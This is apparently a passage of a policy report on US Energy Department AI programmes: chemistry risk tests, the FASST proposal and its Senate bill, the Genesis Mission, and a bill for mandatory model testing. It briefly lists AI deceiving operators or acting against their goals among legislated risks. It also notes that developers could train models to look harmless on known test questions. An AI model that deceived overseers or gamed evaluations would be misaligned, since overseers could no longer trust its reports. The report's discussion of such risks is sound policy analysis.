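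The companies also had a commercial interest in the event. OpenAI's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) presented the day as a way to advance science and strengthen American leadership in AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, visited the Oak Ridge session with Energy Secretary Chris Wright and said he hoped AI would make scientists 10 or 100 times more effective. Wright compared AI development to the Manhattan Project and called it a race that the United States must win.

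According to MeriTalk, OpenAI said that data from the event would go into a follow-up report, but none appears to be public. OpenAI's summary gives the number of people, questions and prompts, but no scores, error rates or comparison with scientists working without AI. It does not mention Anthropic's models. On the public evidence, the Jam was an exercise in adopting AI, which showed that many scientists were willing to try the models and gave them practice. The laboratories may have kept more useful data, and 4,000 real research questions would make an excellent test if experts had recorded which answers were right.

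Smaller events have produced more public evidence. Argonne's session in November 2024 had only 180 recorded conversations, but the laboratory published the survey results and a list of suspected weaknesses. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes Oak Ridge's one-day workshop in May 2025, at which staff tried frontier models on nuclear energy research.

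### Few public tests of harmful use

Most of the laboratories' public tools test whether someone can attack a model, and their most complete published results concern whether models are useful to scientists. Much less of their public work tests whether a model can help someone do harm. The Los Alamos biology study is the clearest example of such a test because it observed what people could do with a model's help.

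Argonne and Livermore also developed ChemRisk, a set of chemistry questions. Cappello and colleagues describe it in the same paper that presents their tests of scientific usefulness. The questions cover recognising molecules and predicting their properties and the results of reactions, with an emphasis on properties that matter for explosives. In a preliminary run, GPT-4o and o1 both correctly answered every question about recognising molecules and 60% of those about reactions. On properties, GPT-4o scored 40% and o1 100%. Every score is a multiple of 20%, so each may rest on as few as five questions.

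Even a much larger version of ChemRisk would have trouble separating useful chemical knowledge from dangerous knowledge. It draws on standard chemical databases, and a high score that worries a security official would please a chemist looking for a new material. Its developers call it a proxy, and planned to work with other laboratories and NIST on more safety tests of this kind. Earlier general-purpose safety tests covered little of this subject. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one such test from 2024, TrustLLM, was used by its researcher Bhavya Kailkhura and others to compare 16 models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, using 30 public datasets. Kailkhura later helped write the Argonne paper, which notes the lack of multiple-choice safety tests designed for high-risk sciences.

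Stormbreaker could add evidence on cyberattacks, because operators can use it to test how well an AI system would help an attacker or a defender. DOE's announcement includes no results from such tests.

Secrecy probably explains part of the gap. DOE's 2025 strategy lists AI models for nuclear non-proliferation that work in secure settings and calls them critical for assessing the nuclear risks of outside companies' models. The laboratories seem to be building some AI models partly to help test others, but the strategy does not explain how they would help.

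Funding may be another reason. The Argonne paper, Livermore's contribution to it, Lantern and the Los Alamos study all drew on Laboratory Directed Research and Development funds, which laboratories can spend on research they choose. CESER's programme funds work on the grid. The only harmful uses of AI that AI-FORTS covers are attacks on energy infrastructure, so it would be unlikely to fund another study of beginners in a biology laboratory.

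## The FASST proposal of 2024

The laboratories paid for much of their published AI safety research from small discretionary funds. In May 2024 DOE proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a far larger, single AI programme that would draw on all 17 laboratories. One of its four parts was titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems", which suggests a safety programme. Whether FASST was in fact a safety programme affects any comparison with DOE's later work.

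### What DOE wanted to build

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST at an AI conference in Washington. According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*, he asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". DOE would train such models on its own supercomputers, using data from its experiments. A model might then propose a new material for a laboratory to make and test. DOE and Microsoft had already used this approach to design a battery material that needs 70% less lithium.

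Helena Fu, whose office led the proposal, told Axios that FASST would take on problems that companies "won't be investing in or can't invest in". Nuclear weapons are the obvious example, since a company cannot simply train a model on secret stockpile data. DOE also wanted AI to help protect the power grid. When it announced its roadmap in July 2024, the department argued more generally that the government "must develop capabilities for this key technology" (Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science, Security* (2024)).

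Some outsiders thought the government was already well behind. Lockwood (2024), in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt*, wrote that DOE used to set the direction of high-performance computing but now had to join an industry that was already moving ahead without it. On this view, the purpose of FASST was to find DOE a useful place in that industry.

Divyansh Kaushik, of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, called FASST arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative, but he saw a danger in training a model on classified data. Secrets once spread across many archives would be in one place, and a spy who gained access to the model might extract many of them.

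### The four pillars

DOE called the four parts of FASST "pillars". Fu described them to a scientific advisory committee in September 2024, in slides titled *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024).

| Pillar | What DOE planned |
|---|---|
| Data | Turn its classified and unclassified scientific data into a form that AI models can learn from, and let partners use it |
| Computing | Build energy-efficient AI supercomputers, networks and storage, partly through agreements with vendors |
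| Safe, secure and trustworthy models | Develop, train and test very large AI models for science |
| Applications | Use the models for work such as battery and drug research, and connect them to laboratories where robots run the experiments |

The third pillar was mostly about building models. Only one sentence addressed safety. In it, DOE said that developing the models would also give insight into how AI systems behave at scale, which would let it predict and manage "emergent behaviors", meaning unintended abilities or habits that appear as a model grows. DOE did not say how many tests it would run, what result would count as dangerous or how it would respond to a dangerous result. The models it promised to test were its own. Fu's slides used a more accurate label for the pillar, "safe, secure, trustworthy science-based models".

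The idea behind that one sentence was reasonable. Someone who tests a finished commercial model usually cannot see how it came to behave as it does. A laboratory that trains its own model can save copies during training and look for when a behaviour first appeared. But DOE presented this knowledge as a by-product of building models for science, and lessons from a model trained on physics and chemistry data might not apply to a chatbot.

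DOE tested companies' models separately from FASST. Fu's slides list the tests under Executive Order 14110, on a different page from FASST, and Axios described NNSA's red-teaming as already under way because of the order. DOE later attributed NNSA's lead role in testing AI models for nuclear risks to Biden's memorandum, and that role did not depend on FASST being established first.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

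DOE could not build anything on this scale without Congress. On 10 July 2024, six days before DOE published its roadmap, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to establish FASST in law. Manchin argued that using the existing laboratories would be quicker and cheaper than starting from scratch, according to Utility Dive. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), or S. 4664, authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, a total of $12 billion. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations law, often at a lower level.

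The bill went a good deal further on safety than the roadmap. It required DOE to run a programme to "evaluate and mitigate" the safety and security risks of AI, in consultation with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security and Commerce. DOE would have to draw up a taxonomy of risks, covering at least seven abilities of AI systems:

- generating information at a given level of classification
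- helping to produce nuclear weapons information
- helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy security
- helping to create malware and other serious cyber threats
- undermining public trust in AI or in national security
- deceiving a human operator or a computer system, or working against an operator's goals
- acting with little human involvement in ways that conflict with human intentions

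NNSA and other agencies were already working on several of these. The last two concerned AI systems that misbehave without anyone asking them to, which went beyond the tasks that Biden gave DOE in his 2023 order and 2024 memorandum. Those tasks concerned people misusing AI to cause harm. The bill also required research on alignment, which it defined as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions".

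However, the taxonomy was the only specific product the bill required of the risk programme. The bill set no schedule for tests and gave DOE no right to examine a company's model. Depending on their interest, the Secretary could have used the bill to set up a large testing operation, or could have just written the taxonomy and funded a few projects.

The bill reserved money for workforce training and research centres, but not for safety. At least 10% of the total, or $240 million a year, had to go to educating and training an AI workforce. DOE also had to set up at least eight AI research centres at its laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year, or another $240 million in total. If the two did not overlap, these minimums would take a fifth of the budget, and the risk programme would have to compete with supercomputers, data and model-building for the remaining $1.92 billion. Some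 of the centres' money might have gone to safety, because one of their purposes was "safe and trustworthy deployment".

The bill defined a "foundation model" as, among other things, one that is good at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Executive Order 14110 had used almost the same words for models that the government wanted to monitor. The bill also directed the Secretary to develop "best-in-class AI foundation models". Read literally, it ordered DOE to build potentially dangerous models. The drafters probably just borrowed a convenient definition, but a model that is good enough at pathogen biology to help design drugs may well be dangerous.

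### What respondents said about testing

In September 2024 the Department of Energy (DOE, 2024) asked the public for advice on FASST. Only one of its 16 questions was about testing. In that question, DOE asked about the red-teaming and safety tests it was already running, especially those for nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological threats. DOE also asked how to weigh the benefits of releasing models openly against national security.

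The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security answered both in detail. Its *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security* (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024) proposed four steps. DOE would decide which abilities could lead to a pandemic, set measurable limits for them, test each model before release, and apply safeguards that became stricter the further a model exceeded the limits, up to stopping development. Setting the limits before testing matters because officials who have already paid for a model and seen its score will be tempted to set the limit just above that score.

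Hanke and colleagues worried about the models DOE might build as well as the ones it might test. A chatbot could teach beginners what experts already know. A model trained on biological data could produce designs that are new to experts, and an uplift trial with beginners would not detect this. Hanke and colleagues therefore wanted DOE to avoid building models likely to create pandemic-level risks unless a formal review found that the benefits outweighed the risks. Even then, they did not want DOE to release the models publicly.

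Testing such a model is risky. Hanke and colleagues opposed laboratory experiments to confirm that a model could help cause a pandemic, and suggested safer substitutes using harmless organisms. They also wanted models tested in combination with each other and with automated laboratories, since a design that is useless as text may become useful when an automated laboratory can make it. FASST's fourth pillar proposed connecting models to such laboratories.

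Respondents disagreed about how open the tests should be. Hanke and colleagues feared that detailed results could become a "roadmap" for misuse, and that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to appear harmless. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wanted FASST to prioritize open source throughout and to involve the open-source community in red-teaming. Both could have had some of what they wanted, because volunteers can look for ways around a model's safeguards without seeing secret questions about weapons, although the more serious tests would have to stay closed.

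The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) urged DOE to test for both misuse and failures that involve no malicious user. The comment suggested working with the AI Safety Institute and with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. It also proposed that the test results determine how much of a model DOE released and how carefully it checked users' identities.

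Testing mattered less to some other supporters. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, wrote mainly about data and cloud computing. SIIA (2024) supported building models in two sentences but did not mention testing them. It also raised a staffing problem, citing an estimate by Argonne's Rick Stevens that FASST would need about 2,000 more staff to develop and evaluate models and reorganise data. The Senate bill required DOE to hire and train at least 500 researchers. Public Knowledge's *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) backed FASST as a way to build up federal expertise and public AI infrastructure.

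Comments were due by 11 November, but in December DOE reopened the comment period until 17 February 2025 because of "overwhelming public interest", according to the department's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024). The new deadline fell four weeks after Trump took office.

### A science programme with a safety part

The best argument for calling FASST a safety programme is that the bill listed a broader range of risks than DOE's existing duties covered and would have given the department's AI risk research a statutory basis. Spending on safety could also have been large, since even 5% of $2.4 billion a year is $120 million.

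FASST was mainly a science programme. If Congress had deleted every safety provision, DOE would still have had a plan to collect data, buy supercomputers, and train and use models, while the safety provisions alone would have left it with a taxonomy, some alignment research and no models of its own to study. Officials consistently described the purpose as building the world's most powerful scientific AI. Safety mattered because DOE clearly wanted models that its scientists could trust, but it was one requirement of the AI that DOE wanted to build.

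So the failure of FASST cost DOE a possible source of money for safety research, without ending any test of a commercial model.

### How far the proposal got

The Senate energy committee approved the bill on 19 November 2024, two weeks after the election, according to AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act*. The committee's version kept the eight centres and the risk programme, and added two items to the list of risks, one for hackers compromising an AI system's data and one for anything unforeseen. It dropped the $2.4 billion a year and the minimum sums for the centres and workforce training, so the $12 billion often associated with FASST was in the bill for only about four months.

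The bill went onto the Senate calendar on 21 November, and FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* records no vote after that. The bill and a related House bill, H.R. 9671, lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Manchin, the Senate bill's main sponsor, left the Senate at the same time.

The proposed sums varied enormously.

| Proposal | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kaushik's estimate of what FASST would need | Tens of billions of dollars over five years | Never a formal request |
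| S. 4664 as introduced | $2.4 billion a year | Removed in committee |
| Biden's budget request, as Kaushik cited it | $455 million | Not enacted as a FASST budget |
| Senate appropriators, August 2024 | A new $100 million line for AI, and at least $160 million for AI across the Office of Science | Not enacted |

CRA's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024) reported that the appropriators expressly supported FASST, but the new funding line they proposed was less than a twentieth of the annual sum in the original bill, and it did not become law. Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* records that the House broke off debate on its version of the spending bill in July 2024, while the Senate's had only come out of committee. In March 2025 Congress largely extended the previous year's funding instead. FASST never got its own budget, though the laboratories could still spend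 their ordinary research budgets on AI.

### What became of the office

DOE had launched Fu's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies in December 2023, as Executive Order 14110 had instructed. The office coordinated the department's work on AI, biotechnology, quantum science and microelectronics, and led work on its internal AI rules. Fu was also DOE's chief AI officer. S. 4664 would have established the office in law and made advising on "inadvertent or deliberate misuses of technology" part of its mission. Because the bill failed, the Secretary remained free to reorganise the office.

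DOE did so in November 2025. McKenzie (2025) reported in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization* that the office had become the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps. According to Holland & Knight (2025), a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum would lead the development of supercomputers and AI. FedScoop suggested in *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* that the new office might take over some of the old office's functions, but DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions.

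For fiscal year 2027, DOE requested $3 million and eight staff for the renamed office, whose director is the department's deputy chief AI officer (Department of Energy's *Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps (OSTR)*). The request shows no separate appropriation for the two previous years, so the office presumably relied on money from elsewhere in the department. The office still supports responsible use of AI inside DOE, but its published mission description focuses on coordination and planning and does not mention misuse or model testing.

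### The parts that came back

The data pillar was the first part of FASST to be revived. Section 50404 of the tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025 provided $150 million to prepare DOE's scientific data for AI and start work on models that use it. In November, DOE asked for advice on a consortium of laboratories and companies to do this (Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025)).

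Lockwood now describes FASST as replaced by the Genesis Mission, which took up the broader plan to combine data, computing and models. FASST's old web address leads to DOE's "Super Intelligence" page, where the department promises an integrated platform of supercomputers, scientific data and experimental facilities. That description recognisably includes three of FASST's four pillars. A separate Senate bill revived the idea of a DOE programme, set out in law, to evaluate AI risks, and would make testing mandatory.

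## The Genesis Mission

FASST lapsed because Congress never passed the bill behind it. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order, so DOE could start without waiting for Congress, using money and machines it already had. The programme grew quickly in its first year, but Congress has not agreed on its budget.

### Executive Order 14363

Trump signed the order on 24 November 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), has seven sections.

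Section 1 compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It calls for an AI platform that uses federal scientific data to train foundation models for science and to build AI agents. The agents are to "test new hypotheses", automate research and speed up discovery. The only testing the section mentions is the testing of scientific ideas.

Under Section 2, the Secretary of Energy runs the mission inside DOE, and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. The Secretary may choose a political appointee to manage the mission day to day. The job went to Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, who led research at IBM before joining the administration, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

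Section 3 requires DOE to build and run the American Science and Security Platform. The platform should combine supercomputers and secure cloud computing, AI agents, simulation tools, foundation models for individual sciences, datasets, and experimental and manufacturing equipment that AI can direct.

Section 4 requires DOE to list at least 20 problems of national importance for the platform to work on, and to update the list every year. The problems must span fields such as biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

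Under Section 5, other agencies are to contribute data and co-ordinate their funding, and the science adviser is to set up fellowships at the laboratories. DOE must write standard agreements for working with companies, including rules on who owns discoveries from AI-directed experiments.

Section 6 requires a yearly report to the President on the platform's status, users, scientific results and partnerships, and on any further powers DOE needs. Section 7 contains the usual legal terms and makes the order's implementation depend on available funding.

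| Days allowed | Date | What DOE owed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | A list of at least 20 challenges |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | An inventory of available computing, storage and networks |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | A first set of data and models, and a plan for adding more |
| 240 | 22 July 2026 | A review of robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 | 21 August 2026 | An attempt to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
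| One year | 24 November 2026 | The first annual report |

DOE only had to "seek to demonstrate" an initial working platform within 270 days. Biden's 2024 memorandum used a similar phrase for NNSA's testing of nuclear risks from AI.

The order does not mention the mission's best-known goal, doubling scientific productivity within a decade, but DOE was using it within weeks of the order. A December 2025 release, reprinted in insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), describes the platform as designed to double "the productivity and impact" of American science and engineering investments. Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7.2% a year, but it is less clear what has to grow. The order's reporting section mentions scientific advances, publications and prototypes, and a laboratory could easily double its publications without doubling its discoveries.

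In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* made the goal vaguer still by referring to doubling the country's research "output". Productivity is output per dollar or per researcher, whereas a government can raise output just by spending more. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, urges DOE to choose challenges with measurable outcomes and Congress to insist on concrete goals.

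### One experiment, from hypothesis to result

DOE's plans for the mission include a loop in which AI proposes an experiment, machines carry it out and the AI learns from the result. DOE's current list of challenges, *Genesis Mission*, describes parts of this loop under materials, autonomous laboratories and nuclear weapons. A search for a new battery material might run as follows, with invented numbers.

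1. A scientist specifies the properties she wants, such as high conductivity and no cobalt. Researchers call this inverse design, because it starts with the properties and works back to the material.
2. A foundation model that has learned from DOE's materials data proposes 100,000 compounds.
3. An agent runs a quick AI estimate of each compound's behaviour and keeps the best 1,000. It then sends those to a supercomputer for full physics simulations, which leave 20.
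4. The agent writes instructions for a robotic laboratory, which makes the 20 compounds and measures them, perhaps with one of DOE's X-ray machines.
5. Software compares the measurements with the predictions and returns both to the model, including the failures. The model proposes another 20.
6. After several rounds, the scientist receives the best few candidates and decides which to pursue.

NNSA wants a similar loop for purifying plutonium. The system would invent and test methods and show scientists only the best ones, so that work that now takes months would take days.

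Some parts of this already work. The Department of Energy's *ModCon Confab26* (2026) slides describe six live demonstrations that DOE teams gave in July 2026. In one, an agent took 55 minutes to move a research program called MATEY from the Frontier supercomputer to another machine, Polaris, fix six errors and run a training job, without human help on the computing. In another, a team turned 95 data files into a searchable catalogue in under two hours. A graduate student might have needed days for either job. But both jobs were done entirely on computers, where a failed attempt wastes little, whereas a robot that spoils a sample may use up material that took weeks to prepare.

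The platform's shared base is the American Science Cloud, which connects models, data, software and supercomputers across the laboratories, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*. Teams can also add their own agents and models by registering them, according to the Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data*. The Department's *American Science Cloud* describes this as groundwork for "autonomous, AI-driven science at scale".

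Autonomy makes reliability more important. Suppose the loop has 20 automated steps and each is right 98% of the time. If errors are independent, all 20 will be right only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A scientist who sees only the top candidates would probably notice a bad one when it failed in testing, but she would be much less likely to notice that a mistake in step 3 had thrown away a good one.

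### The first year in numbers

According to DOE's own account, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), published on the order's first anniversary, the department had chosen 297 research projects involving 369 institutions. A $293 million call for proposals in March had drawn more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice as many as any comparable DOE call.

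On those figures, about 6% of submissions succeeded. The real success rate may be higher, because the 5,000 could include letters of intent. In its webinar slides, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), DOE "strongly encouraged" teams seeking the larger awards to submit these letters.

Most of the projects are small. Phase I awards, for trying out an idea, range from $500,000 to $750,000, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE kicks off $293M Genesis Mission solicitation* (2026). Phase II awards pay large teams to develop an approach that already looks promising. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the 278 awards DOE announced in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. In October DOE added six Phase I projects and 12 Phase II projects. The Phase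 II projects are worth $159 million in total, an average of about $13 million each.

The awards seem to add up to more than the call offered. At the advertised award sizes, all the Phase I projects would cost between $140 million and $210 million. The Phase II awards add about $220 million, for a total of at least $360 million. The difference is probably partly because Phase II projects run for several years, so future budgets would have to cover some of the cost.

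The list of challenges also grew, from the 26 that the U.S. Department of Energy announced in February 2026 to 33 now. Nearly all of the original 26 came from the department's own fields, but other agencies helped write the current list. The additions include childhood cancer, veterans' health and NASA's archives. The White House said in July that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion, but that announcement does not separate new money from existing programmes, data and facilities.

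Companies and other partners have promised $2.5 billion, up from the $800 million that DOE announced in July. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the support as computing, access to models, "tokens and more". Tokens are the small units of text that AI companies use to charge customers. The mission's consortium of outside partners grew from about 40 organisations in July to about 70 by November.

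A contribution of this kind is worth less to DOE than the same sum in cash. If a company donates access with a list price of $100 million but would have sold it to the government for $40 million, DOE has saved $40 million, and it cannot pay a technician with tokens. The gifts may also affect the laboratories' independence when they test those companies' models.

DOE also counts Lux, at Oak Ridge, as the mission's first supercomputer. DOE brought it into service in less than a year. DOE and the chip company AMD had announced Lux in October 2025, a month before the order, so the machine was already planned when the mission began.

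DOE's Genesis releases used the term "AI" until September 2026. The wording changed after Trump's order of 29 September on the government's terminology. *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a DOE page last changed on 18 September 2026, says that the mission will "harness AI for breakthroughs". A later DOE version has "Super Intelligence (SI)" in the same sentence, and the anniversary account calls Lux an "SI supercomputer".

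"Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, so the new label makes modest projects sound alarming. One October award, for example, will fund the collection of data on RNA structure so that "SI models" can help engineer hardier crops. Some projects still have "AI" in their names, such as the "Multi-agent AI Expert" for geothermal energy. Nothing in the October release suggests that the technology changed along with the label.

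### Prometheus

Prometheus is one of the mission's biggest projects. Idaho National Laboratory leads it with 32 partners, and it covers nuclear power plants from design and licensing through construction to operation. It appears to be the three-year, $60 million nuclear award that DOE described in July as its largest. Split evenly, that would be about $625,000 per partner per year.

The project is part of a challenge in which DOE wants AI to let companies deliver reactors at least twice as fast and to cut operating costs by more than half. DOE links these targets to a plan to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

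Much of the planned work uses surrogate models, which are AI models trained on thousands of runs of a slow physics simulation to predict its results. Suppose an engineer wants to move a coolant pipe, and a full simulation of heat and flow takes ten hours. A surrogate might predict the result in a second, so she could try 5,000 layouts in about an hour and a half and then run the full simulation on the best five.

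Agents could also help with licensing. A change to a pipe may affect hundreds of pages of safety analysis, and an agent could find the passages that no longer match the design. During operation, a "digital twin" (a simulation continuously updated with readings from the plant) could warn staff when a pump begins to behave oddly.

A surrogate is most reliable in situations similar to those it was trained on, but reactor accidents tend to begin with unusual combinations of events. An engineer who relied only on the surrogate could therefore get a confident but wrong answer when the danger is greatest. DOE says it will use "explainable" AI and keep people involved in the decisions. It is also counting on a partnership with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors and has reason to be sceptical of calculations that nobody can explain.

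It will be hard to tell by 2029 whether Prometheus has worked, because few plants designed with it from the start could be running by then. The time it takes to prepare a licence application, or the number of mistakes reviewers find in one, would give earlier evidence. Construction is a tougher test, because software can find a clash between two pipes before anyone pours concrete but can't fix a shortage of trained welders.

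### Security for the platform, and tests of the models

Genesis includes a good deal of work on security and reliability, but very little of it concerns whether an AI model could help someone do harm.

| Question | What Genesis includes | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider steal data or tamper with the platform? | Several requirements in the order | No separate figure in the order |
| Are the AI's scientific answers correct? | Checks within research projects | Part of each award |
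| Can someone attack an AI model used on the power grid? | Livermore's testbeds, which DOE links partly to Genesis | DOE's energy cybersecurity programme |
| Could a model help someone build a weapon? | No duty in the order and no challenge | None identified |

The order is most detailed on protecting the platform. DOE must follow federal rules on secrecy, supply chains and cybersecurity, set uniform standards for outside users and vet everyone who wants access. DOE's *Infrastructure Team Fact Sheet* describes a group with experts from all 17 laboratories that works on making the system secure. These precautions are sensible for a platform that will bring together so much valuable data, but securing the platform and vetting its users won't show whether an AI model on it can teach secret information to someone who shouldn't have it.

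None of the 33 challenges is about testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Two come fairly close.

"Software Understanding for National Security" would use AI agents to work out what unfamiliar software does, including old programs that run infrastructure. This approach might expose a hidden flaw in the software around an AI model. It would help less with the model itself, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training.

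The other, on biological threats, includes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening could stop an attacker from buying the DNA, whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook. It reduces the damage a dangerous model could do, even if nobody has tested the model.

The list also includes NNSA plans to use AI for nuclear weapons work. One challenge aims to shorten the development of weapon components and systems from years to months. Another includes a commitment to human supervision, "keeping weapon professionals responsible for high-consequence technical judgment". This would guard against AI mistakes in the stockpile but has little to do with what a commercial model could teach an outsider.

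The missing tests could matter most in biology. The challenge "Predicting Living Systems" aims to make biology as predictable as physics, using models connected to automated laboratories. Hanke and colleagues had warned DOE about that combination in 2024. The challenge's description includes no test for misuse. A model that predicts how a virus adapts to human cells probably needs one, though a model of how crops respond to drought hardly does. DOE could add a check when teams register models on the platform. The check would be most useful before any public release, and DOE launched a "Genesis Open Models Initiative" in August.

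The awards are harder to classify because DOE publishes them mainly as titles. DOE's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026) includes projects on particle collisions, rare-earth separation and an agent that writes code for new AI chips. Livermore, which built two testbeds for attacks on AI, leads ten Genesis projects. DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore lab leading 10 projects under AI-focused Genesis Mission* (2026) describes projects on topics including fusion targets, the design of metal-containing proteins, and "uncertainty-aware" methods for studying the universe. An uncertainty-aware model estimates how wrong it might be, which is useful for reliability.

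The University of Arizona has won an award in "trustworthy AI", according to Arizona Technology Council's *Member News July 2026* (2026). That phrase could cover many things, from accurate error bars to resistance to attack. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026), the call also included four topics for the mission's "cross-cutting needs", where research on reliability would fit.

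The word "evaluating" can also mislead, because it can refer to scientific usefulness rather than safety. *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*, from Sandia National Laboratories, describes teams evaluating whether AI speeds up discovery or improves predictions. In its slides, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) warns applicants that a general score such as "95% accuracy" will not win funding unless it comes with a measure of scientific results. This is a good standard for choosing science projects, but it gives teams little reason to study how their models fail unless the failures interfere with the science.

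DOE's award announcements don't give total funding for AI testing, reliability or security, but the amount is probably small. If ten Phase I projects were entirely about these subjects, they would together receive at most $7.5 million, less than 3% of the $293 million call.

Gil told Axios in June that the government's attitude to AI should be "much more proactive", and Axios reports that he wants the government to shape new technologies before a crisis. Safety testing would fit that aim well, and the order does not stop DOE from doing it. But the order gives him deadlines for computers, data and robots, and does not require his yearly report to the President to cover dangerous models.

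### Who pays

DOE has had trouble getting Congress to fund Genesis at the scale it wants. For fiscal year 2027, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Wilkinson reports that both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, about 39% of what the White House requested. Gil told Wilkinson in November that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact.

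There are also concerns about the rest of DOE's research budget. In April, Liu (2026) pointed out in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the agencies leading the government's AI work faced significant budget cuts. In November, Gil discussed the concerns about DOE's other research in an interview for the American Institute of Physics's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

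Whether Genesis diverts money from other research depends partly on what "divert" means. It would be serious, and possibly illegal, for DOE to spend money that Congress had set aside for something else. But DOE has wide discretion over which projects to fund within a programme. Suppose a physics programme has $100 million for new grants and reserves $20 million of it for proposals that use AI. All the money still goes to physics, but a physicist whose work doesn't need AI can now compete for only $80 million.

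Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, which reproduces the March call, lists six DOE offices behind it, including those for nuclear energy, electricity and environmental clean-up. This gives some cause for concern, because if the offices paid for the call from flat budgets, they had less for everything else. The effect on the whole department would still have been modest, since the full $293 million is less than 4% of the more than $8 billion that the Office of Science alone spends each year. A small programme that contributed a large share could have been affected much more.

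On the other hand, some of the money went to research that DOE might have funded anyway. One July award funds the use of machine learning to study jets of particles in a quark-gluon plasma, a state of matter that DOE's nuclear physicists have investigated for decades. For a group like that, Genesis may change little beyond the application form and the amount of computing available. Other groups probably found it harder to adapt, because Argonne's slides also rule out "AI bolted onto a pre-existing science plan".

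New money covers part of the cost of Genesis. DOE's first awards, $320 million in December 2025, drew partly on the tax law Trump signed that July. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the awards went largely to the national laboratories and included $30 million to Argonne for the consortium that builds the models. A fair test of whether Genesis has taken money from other research would exclude these awards and compare DOE's spending on each research programme outside Genesis in 2025 and 2026.

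Since October the department has operated under a temporary law that holds spending at 2026 levels and expires on 11 December. If Congress extends those levels again, the next round of Genesis awards will probably compete with other research for the same money. Applications for the three-year follow-on awards are due on 17 December.

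## The Senate bill for mandatory testing by the Energy Department

DOE has had no right to see a company's model in any of its testing work. Biden's directives relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, as the Department of Energy AI Act would have, and the programme that the NSA now helps to run is also voluntary. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making testing compulsory. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or S. 2938, would prohibit anyone from releasing a frontier model in the United States unless its developer took part in a DOE testing programme.

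### Who would have to take part

The bill covers any AI system whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure that Biden's 2023 order used for its reporting rule. Developers can estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the tokens are those of its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

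6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the line. With 16 trillion tokens the total falls to 9.6 × 10²⁵, and the bill would not apply, although the two models would probably be about equally dangerous.

Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion for each token, training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about a twentieth of the threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law.

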